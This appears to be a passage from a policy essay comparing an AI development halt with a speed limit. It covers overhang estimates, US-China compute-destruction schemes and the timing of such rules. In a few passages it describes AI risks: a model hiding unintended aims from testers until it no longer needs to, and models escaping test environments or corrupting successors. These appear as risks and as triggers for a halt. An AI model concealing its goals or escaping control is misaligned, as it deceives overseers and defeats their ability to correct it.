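Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. The car could go over the edge at any of these speeds, so he thinks the driver should stop.

How much slowing down helps depends on whether the fog will lift with time and how close the driver must be to see the cliff edge. Suppose the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 kilometres, and the fog will lift in ten minutes whatever the driver does. At 90 kilometres an hour, the car covers 15 kilometres in that time and has a 75 per cent chance of going over. The chance falls to 71 per cent at 85 kilometres an hour, 42 per cent at 50, and zero if the car is parked. If the fog never lifts,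 any car that keeps moving eventually goes over. But if the driver can see the edge only from close by, staying parked doesn't help them find it.

Supporters of a speed limit expect researchers to learn most from models close to the dangerous level. But Amodei also thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. A halt would leave those models available for study, so his view supports stopping now almost as well as it supports slowing down. His view supports continuing development only once researchers have learned what they can from current models.

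A moratorium on training frontier models would also spare officials many arguments over whether a new model is significantly better than the last one. But a clear rule can still be hard to enforce, and its clarity helps much less if the government can't find clusters of a few hundred chips.

Scher and colleagues base their case for a halt on the danger that AI will cause human extinction. Many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and governments already demand strict precautions against disasters hundreds of times less likely, as in nuclear power. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. It could also open some new routes to authoritarian power, but they think racing is worse. A strict speed limit would also end the race, however, so the choice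 depends on whether the risk left under a limit outweighs the extra drawbacks of a halt.

Delay would also mean more deaths if safe superintelligence would save lives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a rough test of when delay is still worthwhile. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and assumes a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points (if what counts is the survival of the species) and 1 percentage point (if what counts is the lives of people now alive).

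Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily, but is less sure about decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Carlsmith discusses, considered only people alive today and generally found a slowdown worthwhile only if it lasted a few years at most. The test also counts against requiring formal proof of safety before ending a halt, since at some point another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

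### The case for slowing down

felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that delay is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are close to a dangerous level but have not reached it. Researchers can then study the danger more directly, and the models can do more of the work. Suppose the window covers what is now six months of progress and opens a year from now. A six-month halt today would postpone the window by six months without making it any longer. Halving the pace once the window opened would double the time inside it, from six months to twelve.

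A six-month halt inside the window would add just as much time. felipecalerof accepts this and treats slowing and pausing as the same measure at different strengths. But nobody will know exactly when the window opens. A government that halts too early uses up its delay when research is less useful, and learns little about where the window lies. A government that has slowed development instead can slow it further as evidence comes in.

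felipecalerof would still prefer a full halt in some circumstances. One is that harm rises abruptly with capability, and another is that there are no good warning signs. These are the conditions in Häggström's fog, so the two mostly disagree about the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning that everybody could see. But Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a capable model with unintended aims might conceal them until it no longer needed to. Warning signs could then disappear just when models became most dangerous. That is a good reason to halt before models can deceive their testers reliably, even if nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

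Amodei also opposes a halt because of what AI could do for medicine, science and the poor. A speed limit would delay these benefits, while a halt would block any that need stronger models until it ended. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because businesses and scientists have hardly begun to use the models they have. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, existing models would, over some twenty years, change the world about as much as the internet did.

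Companies might find a limit easier to accept than a halt. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that American developers should use 80 per cent of their computation for customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that the change would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent and slightly lower the price of using AI. He also thinks a large part of the American public already wants heavy regulation whatever other countries do. If so, voters might accept either rule, and opposition would come mainly from companies and the president.

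Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading AI developers increasingly agree they may soon need to slow down, but that none can risk doing so alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it would favour a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Häggström rejects waiting for others and belongs to a camp that wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

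In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that AI fits this description. In his example, a country that races and reaches superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and a 60 per cent risk if its rival gets there first. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent. A country that expects its rival to race has reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise its risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, probably for too little gain. Each side then mainly needs to believe that the other will hold back, and inspections can help convince it. This reasoning fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, as Trump appears to.

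The same reasoning supports both an agreed halt and an agreed limit. They differ in how much a violator could gain, which depends on what builds up while the rule is in force.

### What builds up during a halt

If governments forbid large training runs but restrict nothing else, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Each month, a company could train a stronger model than it could the month before, but it is not allowed to. The overhang is the difference between what the company could build and what it has built. Some of the inputs that add to it accumulate more easily than others.

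| Ingredient | During a halt on large training runs |
|---|---|
| Chips | Accumulate while factories keep producing them |
| Methods that work in small experiments | Accumulate unless governments restrict research |
| Training data and practice environments | Accumulate if companies may use existing models to make them |
| Methods that work only at large scale | Hardly accumulate, because nobody can test them |
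| Experience of controlling stronger models | Does not accumulate |

The last row is a danger in itself. After a halt, companies could quickly build models much stronger than any they had ever handled.

For a rough sense of scale, take a halt of one year. At the growth rates used earlier, training runs would have become four times larger and algorithms six times more efficient. Suppose companies keep buying chips at the same rate, but the lack of large experiments halves the growth in efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude. Efficiency then rises only 2.4-fold, and the overhang is

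4 × 2.4 ≈ 10.

The first large run after the year-long halt could use ten times as much effective compute as the last one before it, which is equivalent to about eight and a half months of normal progress. Only about three and a half months of the delay would then be permanent, so a government could not count on AI development staying a year behind the old schedule. Researchers would still have had a full year to work on safety.

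A fixed compute ceiling also creates an overhang, though a smaller one, because companies can use better methods as they find them and only the chips accumulate. A year under the ceiling would delay progress by about five months, but companies could recover nearly all of that time once it was lifted. The delay lasts only if the rule also slows the search for methods or the production of chips. This is a strong argument for limiting research computation as well as the size of training runs.

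How the rule ends matters as much as how large the overhang is. If the halt ends overnight, companies can use the whole tenfold increase in a single run, and testers face the resulting model all at once. Governments could instead end the halt in stages, for example by letting progress run at one and a half times its normal pace until the overhang was gone, which would take about 17 months. The permanent delay would be the same, but testers could examine each new model and stop the process if something went wrong. Governments could also keep the full year's delay by holding progress to its normal pace, but the overhang would remain and they would have to keep enforcing a ceiling.

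An overhang also makes a rule harder to enforce over time, because anyone who broke it would gain an increasingly large jump in capability. felipecalerof points out that this problem may ease under a long restriction. If slower AI progress reduced demand for chips for five years or so, chipmakers would improve their products more slowly. A six-month halt is too short for that, so a rapid rebound would probably follow.

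### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement, includes a very large overhang. The plan would delay superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040. Governments would hold back software improvements while companies kept building data centres. The extra chips would help grow the economy and run safer designs that need more computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability until the mid-2030s, then pause for about a decade at the level of the best human experts while AI systems at that level worked on alignment.

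Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out what might happen if the agreement collapsed. The world's stock of computation would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway process of AI improving itself go about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make the process

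5 × 5 = 25 times faster,

and one in 2040 about 600 times faster. Something that would have taken a year without the agreement would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement breaks down, each country destroys the data centres the other has built since signing, so both return roughly to where they started. The AI Futures Project proposes two ways to make this possible. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres within easy reach of its rival, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then seize or destroy American chips there, which would be much less likely to start a war than firing missiles at Virginia.

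Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so expensive that no government would threaten it over a tariff, but not so expensive that a government would accept a rival's superintelligence instead. Forethought doubts that anyone can strike this balance. Detection might take days, by which time the violator could have finished its model or copied it elsewhere. The violator could also defend its data centres or disable the shutdown codes.

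Forethought's most serious doubt is whether a country would punish the other's violation at all. Fear of retaliation, which keeps countries from launching nuclear weapons, would here discourage a country from doing so, because it would lose its own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would have about half as much computation as the United States by 2040 under the plan, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed their new data centres. Governments might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

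Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not act if the danger seemed small, but argues that they would if they were frightened enough, and that even a failed agreement would have given the world several years to prepare. The second point is reasonable, but the benefit of those years has to outweigh the danger from the much faster race that might follow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes how each side could see and destroy the other's chips, but not how they would make decisions together. This is a serious gap, because a threat as drastic as destroying the other side's chips is useful only if both sides know what would trigger it.

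Forethought would avoid most of the problem by freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, countries would have few spare chips and would need time to build more. But nobody can uninvent an algorithm, secret projects could copy it, and new methods may be harder to control than larger versions of familiar ones. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would start by letting software improve, because governments could always allow more chips later but would struggle to destroy data centres that the economy depended on. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. It is the better choice for a government that doubts it could ever carry out the threat to destroy data centres.

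### When to start

The AI Futures Project agrees that strong restrictions should be in force once AI can fully automate coding. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. In summer 2026, its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought imposing strong restrictions immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would have little or no benefit. All wanted to begin with moderate restrictions so that officials and companies could practise.

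Starting early mostly lengthens the period before full automation. If the greatest danger comes later, the delay comes too soon, and the United States may have used up some of its lead by then. But a government that plans to start a rule later may never do so. Officials may change their minds, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before they agree that it has reached the one that triggers the rule.

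The risk that a later rule never takes effect can outweigh the advantage of waiting. Suppose a month of delay at full automation is worth three months of delay today, and the country can delay for only one month, either now or then. Waiting is then better only if the later rule has more than a one-in-three chance of taking effect. A mild rule today also improves those chances, because it sets a precedent and gives auditors practice. The group's preferred trial is to require companies to use 5 to 20 per cent of their computation for published safety research.

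*Mitigating pause failures*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, goes further. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. This advice is sensible when acting early has few drawbacks, but weaker for a country that can sustain only one short halt, because a halt that ends before the danger arrives may achieve very little.

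A law can also set its own starting date. *What's in a Pause?* (Davidmanheim, 2023) proposed that every country pass a law at once to ban models larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. Governments would have had about fifteen months to create that body, and if they had not, the larger models would have been banned. This deals well with the risk that a rule planned for later never takes effect, although a legislature can repeal the law before the date arrives. felipecalerof mentions the opposite worry, that a government with the power to slow AI might use it even where another policy would work better.

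### How to end

The clearest way to end a speed limit is to publish a schedule of rising ceilings in advance, with a right to delay any step. A halt usually ends when someone judges that further development is safe, and two rival countries may find it very hard to make that judgment together. Carlsmith explains that to show its next model is safe, an American company might have to tell an international body with Chinese staff how it trains its models. The United States would assume that the secrets had leaked, and any hidden Chinese project could use them. Within one country, a regulator can review such evidence without passing it to a competitor.

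Carlsmith wants governments to decide how they will approve new models before they halt development, and to set standards for each stage rather than a single test for ending the halt. The AI Futures Project would publish nearly all AI research under an agreement, which would remove the secrecy problem but give up the American lead in algorithms. A schedule of compute ceilings would require less sharing of secrets but give less assurance that the next model is safe.

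Governments can't count on a moratorium lasting indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before they lapsed in 2026, whereas the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement that depends on thirty years of goodwill between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to hold. A moratorium should therefore include a plan for resuming development within about a decade, even if governments later extend it.

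### Combining the two

The AI Futures Project would begin with a halt and replace it with a speed limit once auditors were ready. This order suits an emergency because a halt within one country needs little preparation. But officials may find it easier to keep extending the halt than to finish preparing the limit, or companies may persuade them to end the halt before the auditors are ready. The law could address both problems by setting a date on which a simple limit, such as reserving a fixed share of computation for customers, automatically replaces the halt.

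Another option is to start with a speed limit and stop if a model proves dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work if a model fails. Other developers are told of the result and pause related work too. They all resume only after they have studied the danger and taken precautions. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence favors slowing down now, slowing down more later, and stopping before training a model that could make humans obsolete.

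Because officials may be slow to act, felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers, which could respond to rising productivity among AI researchers or unusually fast progress on capability tests. Imprecise measurements limit how quickly such triggers can work. If the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising by 28 points a year instead of 14, the difference after three months would be only 3.5 points, hardly more than the width of the uncertainty interval around o3's score. A government would therefore also need a trigger based on single events, such as a model escaping from a test environment or an auditor catching one trying to corrupt its successor.

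felipecalerof would also let companies earn a higher research cap by showing that they could manage faster progress safely. They would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety. A halt with no clear route to approval gives them much less.

### Two cases

The next table compares a speed limit with a moratorium in two cases: the United States acting alone with weak chip tracking, and an agreement with China that includes inspections. In the first case, the speed limit halves the pace of American AI progress.

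| | US alone, half speed | US alone, halt | Agreement, speed limit | Agreement, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay gained | 6.5 to 13 months | 6 to 12 months | Possibly years | Possibly years, but hidden projects may shorten it |
| Capability level | Today's and somewhat above | Today's | Each level up to the shared ceiling | The level at signing |
| Checking | Auditors examine research records | Auditors look for any work not done for customers | Inspectors estimate the computation behind each model | Inspectors search for small clusters |
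| One hidden breach | A company gains on American rivals | A company advances while American rivals stand still | Limited while legal projects stay ahead | Possibly decisive |
| Cost | Later American models, perhaps cheaper use | No new American frontier models | Later models everywhere | No new frontier models anywhere |
| Ending | Raise the research share | Restart before China draws level | Raise the shared ceiling | Both governments must agree |

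The delays in the first case are calculated by assuming that the American lead is 6.5 months and that Chinese companies advance at the frontier's current pace. If American companies halt, Chinese companies catch up in 6.5 months. If American companies continue at half speed, catching up takes 13 months, and American companies make 6.5 months of progress in that time. Progress at the frontier is 6.5 months late either way. If Chinese companies advanced at only three quarters of the frontier's current pace under the limit, they would take 26 months to catch up, and the delay would be 13 months.

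By the earlier estimates, China would take six months to a year to catch up after an American halt, so a speed limit and a moratorium may gain similar amounts of time. The speed limit gives researchers better models to study during that time, and it lets American companies speed up again without restarting large training runs from nothing. For a country acting alone, a speed limit is therefore usually the better choice, with a short halt kept in reserve for an emergency.

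Weak chip tracking matters little inside the United States, where auditors can check sales records and talk to employees. It matters more abroad, because smuggled chips increase China's computing power, and each doubling takes about three months off the US lead. The United States should tighten its tracking before it uses that lead to slow down.

The choice is different under an agreement with inspections, because both countries hold back. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI currently counts 20.2 million chips, so inspectors would miss about 300,000. If those were all H100s in one project, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit and more than ten times the computation behind most Claude models of 2026.

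The danger from the hidden project would depend on what everyone else is doing. Carlsmith calculates that a violator with 1 per cent of the leader's computation could match a frozen frontier in about four and a half years, if the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If it falls sixfold a year, as a newer estimate suggests, the violator would need just over two and a half years. It could catch up sooner than this in either case, because the leader may have used only a small part of its computation on its biggest model. It could also take longer, because a hidden project would have few chips for finding better methods and a halt would slow research elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to start runaway self-improvement.

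If a hidden project has 1.5 per cent of chips, it should stay behind the legal projects under a speed limit, because they keep advancing with far more chips. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in months without an agreement. That is a good argument for an agreement, but it does not make a long halt safe. With that many chips missing, a shared limit that rises slowly looks safer than a halt of many years. A halt of a year or two is easier to defend, particularly if it begins when models are close to a dangerous level of capability and ends in stages.

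Even this case assumes that both governments can account for their chips. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin an agreement that China sincerely wanted. If China did not know where the smuggled chips were, it could not prove that they weren't in a secret project, and the United States would have little reason to take its word. For this purpose, he thinks China's ability to find the chips in its territory matters more than the United States' ability to find them.
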